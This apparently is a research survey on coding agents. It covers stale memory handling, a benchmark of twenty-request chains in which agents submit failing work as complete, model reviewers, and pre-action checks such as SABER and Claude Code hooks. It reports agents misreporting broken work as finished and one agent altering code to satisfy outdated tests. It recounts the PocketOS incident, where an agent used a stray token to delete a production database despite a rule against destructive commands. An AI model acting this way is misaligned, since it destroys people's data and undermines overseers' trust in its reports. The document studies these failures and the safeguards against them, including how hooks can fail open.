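LightMem retrieved the newer statement for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered more than half of those questions incorrectly. When it stored a new statement, its search also found the old one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update.

CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, decides this as soon as new information arrives. A model extracts what has changed and searches for older beliefs that the change might affect, including beliefs about other parts of the user's life. It then keeps each belief, marks it stale, replaces it, or records that the current state is unknown. CUPMEM answers queries from the active memories and blocks premises it has already marked stale.

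CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was largest on false premises, about three-quarters of which CUPMEM rejected, and almost as large on direct questions. CUPMEM was weaker on practical requests, so an agent that knows the user has stopped cycling may still give poor advice about the commute. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no memory system, did better than CUPMEM on these requests.

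Xiong and colleagues independently tested CUPMEM on 60 Type II episodes with a larger Qwen model. It scored 80.6%, against 33.3% for the static memory, but used about two million tokens per episode, roughly nine times as many as the static memory. CUPMEM also relies on a fixed list of areas of a user's life where changes can occur. A version for code would instead need a list of things like interfaces, settings and build steps.

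The scores don't carry over to code, because a coding agent can usually open the file, whereas a personal assistant can only infer from remarks whether someone has moved. The problem with false premises may well carry over, because a delegation message can contain one. If an orchestrator writes, "Since `parse_legacy_date` has only one caller, replace that call and delete the function," the subagent has a task to finish and little reason to question the count. Type II conflicts also occur in code, as when a new settings file makes an old constant irrelevant. The memories in STALE are most like those that code can't confirm, such as a customer's requirements or a team's reason for choosing a library.

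### Following a false memory to its consequences

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, record how memories depend on one another. A link can show that one memory supports another, or that a later memory uses an earlier one. Each memory has one of four states, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Active memories can guide current work.
2. Memories that need verification depend on something that has changed.
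3. Historical-only memories mainly serve questions about the past.
4. Superseded memories state something that newer evidence has replaced.

When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which memories the evidence directly updates, and PACMI marks these as superseded. It then follows links from those memories to others. A memory reached through a "supports" link needs verification, and one reached through a "used by" link becomes historical-only. If several paths lead to the same memory, the strongest state applies. Memories that no path reaches stay active, and PACMI never deletes the original text.

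Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a hotel booking, but the invented web shop works just as well. Suppose the clean-up subagent has stored three memories:

- M1: "`parse_legacy_date` has only one caller, `import_orders.py`."
- M2: "Once `import_orders.py` stops calling `parse_legacy_date`, nothing needs the function."
- M3: "Decision: delete `parse_legacy_date` in the April clean-up."

M1 supports M2, which M3 uses. An agent then records that `refund_report.py` also calls the function. PACMI marks M1 superseded, M2 as needing verification and M3 historical-only, so the plan to delete the function no longer counts as current. A memory that `parse_iso_date` has only one caller should stay active despite its similar wording, because no link leads to it.

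The test had 100 cases in five areas, including finance and the state of software tools, with three questions per case. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, and the best alternative, modelled on the memory system A-MEM, answered 90% correctly. The whole gap came from questions with a false premise, where PACMI scored 97% and the alternative 71%.

These results depend less on the links than on a separate step that compares each question with the superseded memories and warns the answering model about a false premise. Without this step, PACMI's errors on the 100 false-premise questions rose from 3 to 50. When PACMI did not follow the links, its errors on all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The researchers point out that each case had only six older memories and that the model usually received the new evidence anyway, so the links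 might matter more in a larger store.

PACMI also started with a dependency graph that the researchers had annotated, so the test didn't measure whether an agent could find the links itself. In a coding system, the harness could record which memories an agent had read before writing a new one, but that would also link unrelated memories.

Every case had the same chain of three memories, and the two that depended on the first always counted as affected. The test therefore couldn't reveal false alarms, where a memory is flagged because it depends on an outdated one but is itself still valid. Such cases are easy to imagine in code. If a developer renames `import_orders.py`, M1 is out of date, but the function still has only one caller and the plan to delete it is still sound.

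### A case that each method misses

EA-Graph detects changes to anchored text, so it would miss the refund script in the invented case, just as Copilot's citation check would. The new script changes neither the function nor the call in `import_orders.py`, so the hashes still match. To catch it, EA-Graph would have to hash the results of a search for callers and repeat that search later.

CUPMEM reacts to new statements, so it would miss a change that nobody mentions. Suppose a colleague commits a change to the shop's date format from day-first to month-first, and nobody mentions it in an agent session. CUPMEM has nothing to compare with the old memory, so the memory stays active. EA-Graph would detect the change if the memory were anchored to the line that sets the format.

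PACMI would miss an affected memory that has no recorded link to the one that changed. An agent might store one memory that a supplier uploads its orders at 11 p.m. and another that the import job should run at midnight, without linking them. When the supplier moves the upload to 2 a.m., PACMI marks the first memory superseded and leaves the second active, so the job runs before the orders arrive. EA-Graph wouldn't help, because the supplier's schedule isn't in the code. CUPMEM might help, since it searches for affected beliefs without relying on links.

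A harness could combine the methods, for example by treating a changed hash as new evidence and then following the links from the affected memory, but none of the three papers tests this. A memory can also be true but not apply to the task. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real repository histories, attributes failures mainly to agents reusing a memory without reconsidering whether it applied.

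### Obsolete facts that remain in the search results

Detecting a stale memory doesn't help if the agent still sees and believes it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using numbered statements in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. For instance, one statement gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one gives Thomas Kyd, so Kyd counts as the right answer.

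For each of 74 questions, the researchers gave two models four numbered statements, including the newest version of the relevant fact, and told them that when statements conflicted, the one with the higher number was correct. When the other three statements were unrelated, both models answered every question correctly. When the obsolete version of the fact replaced one unrelated statement, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%. In all 50 wrong answers, the model had chosen the obsolete fact.

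In a related test with Qwen2.5-7B, raising the limit on retrieved evidence from 64 to 512 tokens lowered accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was always included.

The obsolete answers were often true in the real world, so the models may have given them because they were familiar from training. Both models are also small and fairly old. A model might be less likely to make this error with an invented function name from a private codebase, but could be just as likely to make it with the old name of a function in a popular library.

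Similarity search is likely to return both the old and current versions of a fact about code. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) gives the example of two almost identically worded memories, one naming the login handler as `authenticate_user` and the other as `login`. Marking the outdated memory invalid isn't always enough. *StaleBench* (2026) tested Graphiti, an open-source memory engine that marks contradicted facts as invalid, and found that its default search still returned them alongside valid ones. In a test with six statements, the current version didn't rank first.

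PACMI lowers the rank of outdated memories and labels their state, but about a third of the entries it retrieved for questions about the present were still outdated or in doubt. Overwriting old memories can lose the record of what used to be true. One system in the PACMI test, which had a model rewrite memories in place, answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly. For a coding task, a harness could leave superseded memories out of the prompt but keep them on disk, where an agent can still look up the reasons for decisions from earlier sessions.

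## Twenty coding requests in a row, with and without an outside check

When an agent wrongly reports a request as done, the next request starts from faulty code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures the effect with BOBA-Bench, a benchmark that gives coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on whatever code the last one left behind. On average, ten models finished 51% of the chains with everything working. When the agents learned from an outside check that a request had failed and had one chance to fix it, the average rose to 59%.

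### How the benchmark works

The requests come from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta grouped successive commits until each group changed both code and tests, and turned each group into one request. They cut the histories into 280 chains. Language models wrote a specification for each request from the developers' tests, commit messages and linked discussions, without seeing the developers' code. The developers' tests also served as the hidden tests.

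Each request follows the same steps:

1. The agent starts a fresh conversation that contains only its standing instructions and the new specification. It works in the repository as the previous request left it.
2. It changes the code, runs whatever checks it chooses, and submits the work as complete.
3. The grader copies the repository to a separate container. There it runs the hidden tests for the new request, together with older tests that should still pass.
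4. The agent doesn't learn the result, and the next request begins.

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents on 100 successive requests for a generated web server and measures how many an agent handles before it fails. BOBA-Bench continues through request 20 even after a failure, so it also shows what agents do with code that is already broken.

A silent miss is work that an agent submits as complete even though it fails the hidden tests. In some silent misses, the new feature is absent or wrong. Others are regressions, in which the agent breaks something that worked before.

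A chain counts as complete if the repository passes every applicable test after request 20, even if the agent made mistakes along the way and repaired them. The strict score requires every request to pass when the agent first submits it and no passing test ever to fail later.

### Requests taken singly and requests inside a chain

Over eight attempts at each chain, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest completion rate, 66.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, 39.2%. The table gives each model's first-attempt results in percent. The last column shows the strict score that a constant failure rate would produce.

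| Model | Requests completed | Chains completed | Strict score | Strict score at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 55.7 | 56.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8 | 60.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2 | 51.8 | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9 | 51.1 | 38.6 | 40.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2 | 51.1 | 36.1 | 39.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2 | 48.9 | 36.4 | 38.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0 | 46.4 | 38.2 | 39.5 |
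| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8 | 45.7 | 32.5 | 34.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8 | 45.4 | 32.9 | 33.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2 | 38.2 | 27.5 | 28.7 |

The order of the seven models in the middle means little, because only two of the 21 pairs among them differ by more than chance would explain.

Cuadron and Gupta report that the models complete 95% of requests taken one at a time. The closest detailed figures are success rates of 93.2% to 96.5% for requests that a model attempted on the developers' own code. Inside a chain, the models completed only 66% to 84% of requests. The chain figures measure something different, because a request inside a chain also counts as incomplete if an older failure remains afterwards.

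Of 55,545 graded requests, 18.3% fell short only because of an older failure. Another 8.6% introduced a new failure, whether or not an older one remained. So the agents did their new work without breaking anything in about 91% of requests, which is much closer to 95% than the completion figures are.

### How small failure rates add up

If an agent has a 3% chance of failing at each request, its chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. With a 6% chance of failure, it is about 29%. The models' rates of first failure range from about 2.8% per request for Opus 5.5 to 6.0% for Opus 4.8.

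The calculation overestimates every model's strict score, by at most three points. One reason is that every model's rate of first failures was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five. For GPT-6 Astra, it doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%.

The calculation doesn't predict the ordinary completion scores, because those also depend on repairs. In the first attempts, 1,697 of the 2,800 chains broke at some point, and 360 of those 1,697 were passing every test again by the end. Repairs usually came within one or two requests or not at all. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

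The fall from 95% to 51% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that one mistake makes the next more likely. Even if every request independently had a 95% chance of success, only 36% of twenty-request chains would finish without a failure. To show the effect, Cuadron and Gupta needed to compare the same kind of request on sound and faulty code.

### Who wrote the code and whether anyone checked it

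The first experiment tested whether agents write code that is hard to build on. At the same point in a project's history, a model attempted the next request eight times on its own earlier code and eight times on the developers' code. Both versions had passed the hidden tests up to that point. Across eleven models, the success rate was on average only one percentage point lower on the model's own code. The gap was clearly different from zero for only three models (Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2), where it was three to four points.

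This comparison covers only points that each model had reached with passing work, between 283 and 332 per model. It can't show whether agents' code is just as good at points they never reached with passing work.

Cuadron and Gupta then let five models continue after a silent miss without telling them about it. The table shows the percentage of next requests that failed their own tests, not counting old failures that were still present.

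| Model | After work that passed | After a silent miss | Same requests on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9 | 30.4 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9 | 29.3 | – |

The failure rate was on average 18 points higher after a silent miss than after work that passed. Part of this gap exists because agents tend to make mistakes in difficult stretches of a project, where the next request is also difficult. Three of the models also attempted the same requests on the developers' code, and the last column uses those results to remove this effect. The remaining difference is 8.7 points for Fable 5, 15.0 for Astra and 19.4 for Kimi K3. For Fable 5, the uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be zero.

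The evidence that unverified mistakes harm later work is good for two models and suggestive for the third. The mechanism is less clear, because the difference persisted even for requests that did not touch the code of the missed request, where one would expect less harm. The difference for those requests was 14 to 26 points, with wide margins of error.

The odds that a request would fail also rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 with each additional unrepaired mistake. But requests that follow many such mistakes come late in chains that were already going badly, so this trend doesn't show whether the mistakes caused the failures.

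### What the agents missed

The agents ran a test command in 97% of requests, but passing made almost no difference. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The agents' tests covered the code they had written but often left out something the request required or earlier requests had established.

Regressions made up 44% of the first failures in a chain. In most of these, the agent broke a feature it had added for an earlier request. In 38.5% of all first failures, the new feature passed its tests and only older behaviour broke, so a user who tried the new feature would have seen nothing wrong.

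In one such case, GPT-5.6 Sol was working on cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are annotations placed above a function. Two of them, `@app.argument` and `@app.option`, each had to register a command when used alone. The agent built this and passed. Request 9, in a new conversation, asked for decorators that could be stacked on one function. The agent searched the repository's history for existing behaviour to preserve, found that the decorators came from the latest commit, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve".

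It rewrote the two decorators so that they no longer registered a command on their own. All 41 application tests it could see passed, and so did the hidden test for request 9, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

The agent itself had made the commit it dismissed, to meet a requirement it could no longer see. The new specification may also have misled it. It said that the argument and option decorators "contribute definition entries" while the command decorator completes the registration, which could be read as permission to change how those two decorators work alone. Five of the ten models passed this request on their first attempt, and the other five broke the same two tests.

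In another case, the visible tests were out of date. Fable 5 had added a function to lkml, a library that reads and writes a data-modelling language, following a specification that called for no colon after a certain name. Two requests later, in a fresh conversation, it found two old tests in the repository that still expected the colon. It noted that these failures predated its current task and were not part of it, but added the colon anyway "so all tests pass", which broke two hidden tests. The project's developers had updated the old tests along with the code, but the benchmark kept the updated versions hidden. An agent would not normally face this conflict when developers merge code and tests together.

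Both mistakes involve requirements that the agent could no longer see. In earlier runs, which included four of the models in the table above, Cuadron and Gupta let each agent keep one conversation for the whole chain. Fable 5 passed every request at its first submission in 65.7% of those chains, compared with a strict score of 36.4% when each request started afresh. The corresponding figures were 52.1% and 36.1% for Astra, 48.2% and 32.9% for Kimi K3, and 43.9% and 32.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They caution that the two kinds of run are not interchangeable, so the fresh start may not explain the whole gap. The benchmark gave the agents no notes from earlier requests. A stored memory of what request 8 required might have preserved the decorators, but nobody has tested this.

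In at least 43 of 300 silent misses sampled from the earlier runs, a test that failed in grading was also failing when it last appeared in the agent's own test output. An orchestrator could have caught these misses by reading that output.

### Models as reviewers of finished code

A second model could review each implementation before the next request begins. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model judged all 2,180 implementations, one at a time.

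The reviewers could read the finished code, write their own tests and run them. Each review could use up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time. The reviewers did not have the hidden tests, and the researchers had removed identifying details from the repository's history.

The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 were lenient. They accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations and rejected at most 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct implementations, but they still accepted 40–55% of the wrong ones. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs.

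The strict reviewers each accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models' wrong implementations. Using a different model as the reviewer avoids this bias, but different models often fail at the same request. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures came at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% expected if their failures were unrelated.

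GPT-6 Astra was far more accurate as the model behind FaithDetector, but there it could check each claim against a record, while a code reviewer has to work out what the right behaviour would be.

The wrong implementations were also hard to catch, because an agent had already tested most of them and declared them finished. Some may not have had any fault a reviewer could detect. A model that re-ran doubtful failures from the benchmark attributed 795 of the 4,787 new failures to the hidden tests, for example because a test was stricter than the specification. Nobody has checked these verdicts by hand, but if they are roughly right, about one failure in six is partly due to the benchmark.

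More of the same checks would probably not have helped much. The reviewers' tests ran and exercised the code in 94–98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed the results by at most two points. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30–56% of these test suites. A stricter policy of rejecting any code that fails such tests would therefore reject a lot of good work.

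Better information does help reviewers. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed six reviewers the official test results for 122 records of agents' work. Five of the six then did better at both accepting correct patches and rejecting wrong ones, and two made no mistakes. Showing reviewers these results is close to giving them the answer, and Guo and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. They think the main remaining difficulty is producing equally reliable checks without the official tests.

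Just reading the right tests may be enough for a useful judgement. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), the older model Claude Opus 4.5 could see the tests but not run them. Given 200 patches, half of them wrong, it judged 86% correctly in a single call. Those patches came from single bug reports, so the figure isn't directly comparable with BOBA-Bench. Still, the contrast suggests that telling a reviewer what to check matters more than giving it time.

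### What one "verification failed" message changes

In the main test of an outside check, the agent received a message whenever a test for the latest request or an earlier one failed. The message was that the repository didn't satisfy the previous specification, with a request to fix this. The agent got one repair round in a fresh conversation before the next request. Cuadron and Gupta ran each model once with this check on all 280 chains and compared the results with that model's first attempt without it.

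Completion rose for every model, but the gains varied widely. GLM-5.3 gained 22.1 points and reached 68.6%, close to Opus 5.5, which rose from 66.8% to 73.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 1.1 points. For three of the ten models, including Astra, the gain could be due to chance. The strict scores hardly changed, because repairs come too late to count toward them.

The repair rounds used between 47 and 294 extra model calls per chain. For a typical chain, total calls rose by 8% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Opus 4.8. The share of chains in which a working test broke also rose for every model, by 3.2 to 8.9 percentage points, although the increase was statistically clear for only four. An agent that starts a repair in a fresh conversation has to work out again how the code fits together, and may damage something else.

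Running a hidden check took about 17 seconds and cost an estimated tenth of a cent in computing. That estimate excludes writing the tests, which would likely cost more for anyone who doesn't already have them.

The message about the failure mattered more than the new conversation. When three models restarted on the same broken code without that message, they did no better than when they continued the old conversation, and Fable 5 did slightly worse.

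### How often the agents repaired a mistake

Cuadron and Gupta give several repair rates, which count different things.

| Conversation | What counts as repaired | Models | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same one, with the message | A silent miss | 5 | 29–45% |
| Fresh one, with the message | All failures open at that point | 2 | 13–17% |
| Fresh one, with the message | A single newly failing test | 10 | 28–60% |
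| Fresh one, no message | A single newly failing test | 10 | 8–30% |

The paper's statement that models repair "a third to a half" of their misses is based on the first row and is slightly generous. The last two rows measure the message's effect in the main test most directly, because they cover all ten models and use the same unit.

The second row is much lower than the third, even for the same models. Opus 5.5 repaired 60% of newly failing tests but cleared only 16.8% of the occasions when something was failing. One likely reason is that these occasions include old failures that had already survived earlier repair rounds. Another is that the message came with the specification of the latest request, even if the failing test belonged to an older one. In the cleo case, the agent would have received the specification for request 9 and a message that it wasn't satisfied, although the agent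 had broken behaviour from request 8.

The next request failed only 3–12% of the time after a successful repair, about the same rate as after work that had passed the first time, compared with 23–31% after an unsuccessful repair. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that a repaired mistake does no further harm. But the mistakes that agents repair may be in easier parts of a project, where the next request would have gone well anyway.

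A fairer estimate counts every case where the agent got the message, whether or not the repair worked. By that measure, the message lowered the next request's failure rate by about 6 to 11 percentage points. Fable 5's rate, for example, fell from 21.8% to 15.1%.

### Naming the failing tests

An agent that is told only that something is wrong has to find the fault itself, so Cuadron and Gupta tried adding the names of the failing tests to the message, without showing the tests. In a continued conversation, this raised the share of misses repaired in one round from 30% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 30% to 47% for Kimi K3. Repeating the message without the names took about three rounds to repair as many. After eight rounds, more than 40% of the misses remained, and the agents had typically made over 70 calls on each of them.

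In a fresh conversation, the test names made a larger difference. Opus 5.5 cleared 44.5% of the open failures in one round, up from 16.8%, and GPT-6.1 Sol cleared 37.1%, up from 12.6%. After four rounds of the bare message, they had cleared only 28.8% and 14.4%. In the cleo case, the failing tests were called `test_argument_decorator` and `test_option_decorator`, so the agent would have known which behaviour to look at even without the old specification.

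But agents that knew the names also changed more code, so they broke working tests more often. Opus 5.5 broke a working test in 12.0% of these rounds, compared with 7.2% with the bare message, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 12.6%, up from 4.9%. Whoever runs such a check should therefore rerun all the tests after a repair, including those that passed before.

### When the check is sometimes wrong

A real check will sometimes reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this by sending the same failure message after a random share of the requests that had passed. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 100 chains that a model completed.

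| Model | Conversation | No check | Check always right | False alarm for 1 in 10 correct requests | False alarm for 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Continued | 44 | 60 | 58 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Continued | 49 | 64 | 64 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fresh | 69 | 76 | 71 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fresh | 52 | 53 | 55 | 51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Fresh | 51 | 53 | 57 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fresh | 49 | 45 | 41 | – |
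| Kimi K3 | Fresh | 48 | 56 | 49 | – |

A dash means the runs had not finished. The two kinds of conversation use different definitions of a complete chain, so the rows are comparable only within each kind.

In continued conversations, occasional false alarms did little harm. One false alarm for every ten correct requests lowered results by at most two points, while one for every two erased most of the gain. The agents usually changed their work after a false alarm, but it still passed after about 98% of these unnecessary repair rounds. The rounds did take time, and at the higher rate of false alarms they accounted for about a third of all model calls.

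Cuadron and Gupta base their advice to users on these results and add that completion never falls below the level without a check, but the fresh conversations don't support this. With a false-alarm rate of one in two, all three models with finished runs ended a point or two below their level without a check. With a rate of one in ten, GPT-5.6 Sol ended eight points below. Each result comes from 100 chains, so most of these differences could be chance. But an agent in a fresh conversation doesn't remember testing the work, and it broke a working test in 3.5–11.4% of the unnecessary rounds, compared with under 2% in a continued conversation.

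The strict reviewers in the earlier experiment rejected around half of the correct implementations, close to the highest false-alarm rate tested here. They also let through about half of the wrong ones, whereas this simulated check caught every real failure. A strict reviewer like these would probably make a poor verification gate, at least for finished code of this kind. A lenient reviewer would cause few false alarms but would let most mistakes through to the next request.

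### What the results apply to

When the check in these experiments reported a real failure, the report was always correct because it came from the developers' tests. Cuadron and Gupta treat the check's benefit as the most any such one-line message could achieve. They suggest that a user who runs the software can often supply the same message, and they advise trying each feature before asking for the next. That would catch many missing features but probably few regressions, since people rarely retry everything that worked before.

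All the projects are in Python and many are small, with a median of 424 lines of code when their first chain begins. The specifications are unusually detailed because language models wrote them from the hidden tests. Other models checked that each specification covered what the tests require, but the planned human review has not happened yet. Real users' requests are usually vaguer, which could make mistakes more common, although real users can also answer questions.

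Nearly all the code predates the models' training. When shown the start of a change, Opus 5.5 could reproduce 19% of the sampled passages almost word for word. It didn't complete significantly more chains in the projects it had memorised, but the data are too sparse to rule out an advantage.

The choice of harness doesn't seem to explain the results. Four models also worked through 58 of the chains in Codex CLI and two other harnesses, and none completed more chains than it had in the simple harness used for the main tests. But each request again started with no memory of the earlier ones, so this doesn't show what a harness with a working memory could do.

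The benchmark also has no orchestrator or subagents. One agent works at a time and passes on only the repository, without a work report. Cuadron and Gupta nevertheless advise that in a multi-agent system, the result of a check should go directly to the subagent that did the work as well as to the agent that delegated it. They infer this from their other results. The inference is plausible because a subagent that is still running has the original brief and its own test output, and agents in their experiments repaired more when they had such information. No experiment has yet compared subagents that receive the result directly with subagents that receive it through an orchestrator's summary.

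## Checks placed before actions that are hard to undo

In the twenty-request experiments, the check came after the work, and the agent could still repair what it had broken. But the check has to come before a consequential action, meaning one that changes shared or live state and is hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a database.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 25 April 2026, Jer Crane posted an account of how a coding agent had deleted the production database of his company, PocketOS, which makes software that rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes the post at length. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It looked for an API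 token, a key that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command, which deleted the database in nine seconds.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" (staging is the test copy of the system) and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. This explanation is also an agent's report on its own work, and a model can give a plausible reason afterwards even if that reason played no part in what it did. But *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms that the command deleted a production volume.

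The false claim was that deleting the volume would affect only staging. A read-only lookup of which environments used the volume's ID should have disproved this. Other checks would have passed, because the token was valid and Railway's API accepted the command as it would have accepted one from a deployment script. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it gave access to the whole account.

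The agent also had a standing instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. It quoted this rule when it explained the deletion afterward. The rule covered only git commands, and it was text that the model could ignore.

For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, although the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Railway eventually recovered the database. Its dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, and its API now does too. Crane blamed the tools, but Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that much of the online reaction went against him.

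### Checking only the actions that change something

An agent that stopped for approval at every step would be of little use. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates mutating actions, which change something outside the model, as cancelling a booking does, from actions that only read, such as looking up a booking.

They studied runs from tau-Bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. For each run, they compared the number of mutating actions with the number in a successful reference run of the same task. They did the same for reading actions, then used logistic regression to estimate how each kind of mismatch affects the odds of success. The table shows how much one extra mismatch lowers those odds.

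| Model | Airline, mutating | Airline, reading | Retail, mutating | Retail, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |

(The paper's abstract swaps the highest airline and retail figures.)

Suppose a Claude Sonnet 4 run on an airline task has an 80% chance of success. One mismatch in an action that changes data would reduce that chance to about 14%, while one in an action that only reads data would reduce it to about 76%.

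This contrast arises partly because the benchmark grades the final state of a database, which an extra cancellation changes but an extra lookup doesn't. The measure also counts actions regardless of their content, so an agent that cancels the wrong booking can have no mismatch. An agent that omits a necessary change does have a mismatch, but a check that runs before mutating actions can't catch the omission.

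Mutating actions made up only 14–18% of all steps, so checking just those interrupts the user about once in six turns. The method, also called SABER, adds an auxiliary model to the one that does the work:

1. The main model proposes an action, and the auxiliary model decides whether it is mutating. Reading actions run immediately.
2. Before a mutating action, the auxiliary model adds a short reminder of the relevant rules to the main model's reasoning.
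3. The auxiliary model describes the proposed action in plain language, with its conditions and effects, and asks the user to confirm it.
4. The main model reads the answer and either carries out the action or revises it. This next action runs without another check.
5. Because confirmations lengthen the conversation, the auxiliary model summarises earlier parts and retrieves only those relevant to the current request.

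In the researchers' example, a customer wants to change a flight, but the fare doesn't allow it. An unchecked agent cancels the booking instead. With SABER, the agent first says it is about to cancel, and the customer replies that they would rather keep the flight.

### What SABER improved

Cuadron and colleagues tested SABER with the same three models. They also corrected tau-Bench, where 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary details, and called the corrected version tau-Bench Verified. SWE-Bench Verified is a separate benchmark that tests whether agents can fix reported bugs in Python projects. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without and with SABER.

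| Benchmark | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-Bench Airline | 49.3 → 63.3 | 45.3 → 62.6 | 51.3 → 56.0 |
| tau-Bench Retail | 64.3 → 71.6 | 77.1 → 76.5 | 73.3 → 78.3 |
| tau-Bench Verified Airline | 58.5 → 78.2 | 78.9 → 82.0 | 72.1 → 80.3 |
| tau-Bench Verified Retail | 66.9 → 77.7 | 81.4 → 83.0 | 82.3 → 81.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 42.6 → 45.1 | – | – |

Qwen gained the most, and two of the twelve tau-Bench results fell slightly. The tau-Bench scores are averages of three runs, and the airline set has only 50 tasks. GPT-5's gain of 3.1 points on the corrected version is therefore about five more successes in 150 attempts.

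The reminder and the confirmation helped about equally when used alone. On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen's score rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with only the reminder, to 68.7% with only the confirmation, and to 78.7% with both. On the corrected retail tasks, either one alone raised the score to just over 80%, but with both it was only 77.7%.

The evidence for coding agents is thin. SWE-Bench has no user to ask, so the researchers could test only the reminder on it. They tested one model, and its score rose by 2.5 points. On tau-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 played the user and had the task's instructions, so it could compare each proposed action with what the customer wanted. A real developer may approve a request out of habit or make the same mistake as the agent.

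When an agent asks permission to delete a volume, the question has to include what a lookup found, such as the environments that use the volume. Otherwise the user may approve the deletion based on the agent's unchecked assumption. If Cursor's agent had asked Crane, "May I delete this staging volume to fix the credentials?", he might well have refused, since he had not asked for any deletion. But someone who also believed that the volume belonged to staging could have agreed.

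The same team (Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presented the paper as a poster at an ICLR workshop. There appears to be no published test of the method on newer models. An unrelated benchmark also named *SABER* (2026) tests coding agents in project workspaces and scores them on their actions and the state they leave behind. Its sandboxes don't fully reproduce cloud permissions, which played a large part in the PocketOS deletion.

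### A gate outside the model

SABER relies on one model to detect a risky action and on another to follow the user's answer. A harness can instead enforce a check itself. In Claude Code, for example, a developer can register a script as a hook. A settings file names the event that triggers the hook, such as `PreToolUse` (before a tool call), and can limit the hook to certain tools.

Anthropic's hooks reference gives the example of a script that blocks forced deletions:

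1. The model asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it.
2. Claude Code holds the call and passes its details to the script.
3. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and returns "deny" with a reason.
4. Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason.

If the script finds nothing wrong, it exits silently with code 0. Anthropic explains that this doesn't approve the call, which still goes through the normal permission process.

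A script can also block a call by exiting with code 2. An example in Anthropic's hooks guide does this to protect certain files from edits. Exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, does not block the call, which *Claude Code Hooks Explained* (2026) calls the most common trap for people who write hooks. By default, most actions also go ahead if a hook crashes. According to an unofficial guide, claude.nagdy.me, developers can now set `onFailure` to "block" so that a crash stops the action. This setting is safer before a deletion, but a broken script will then also stop legitimate work.

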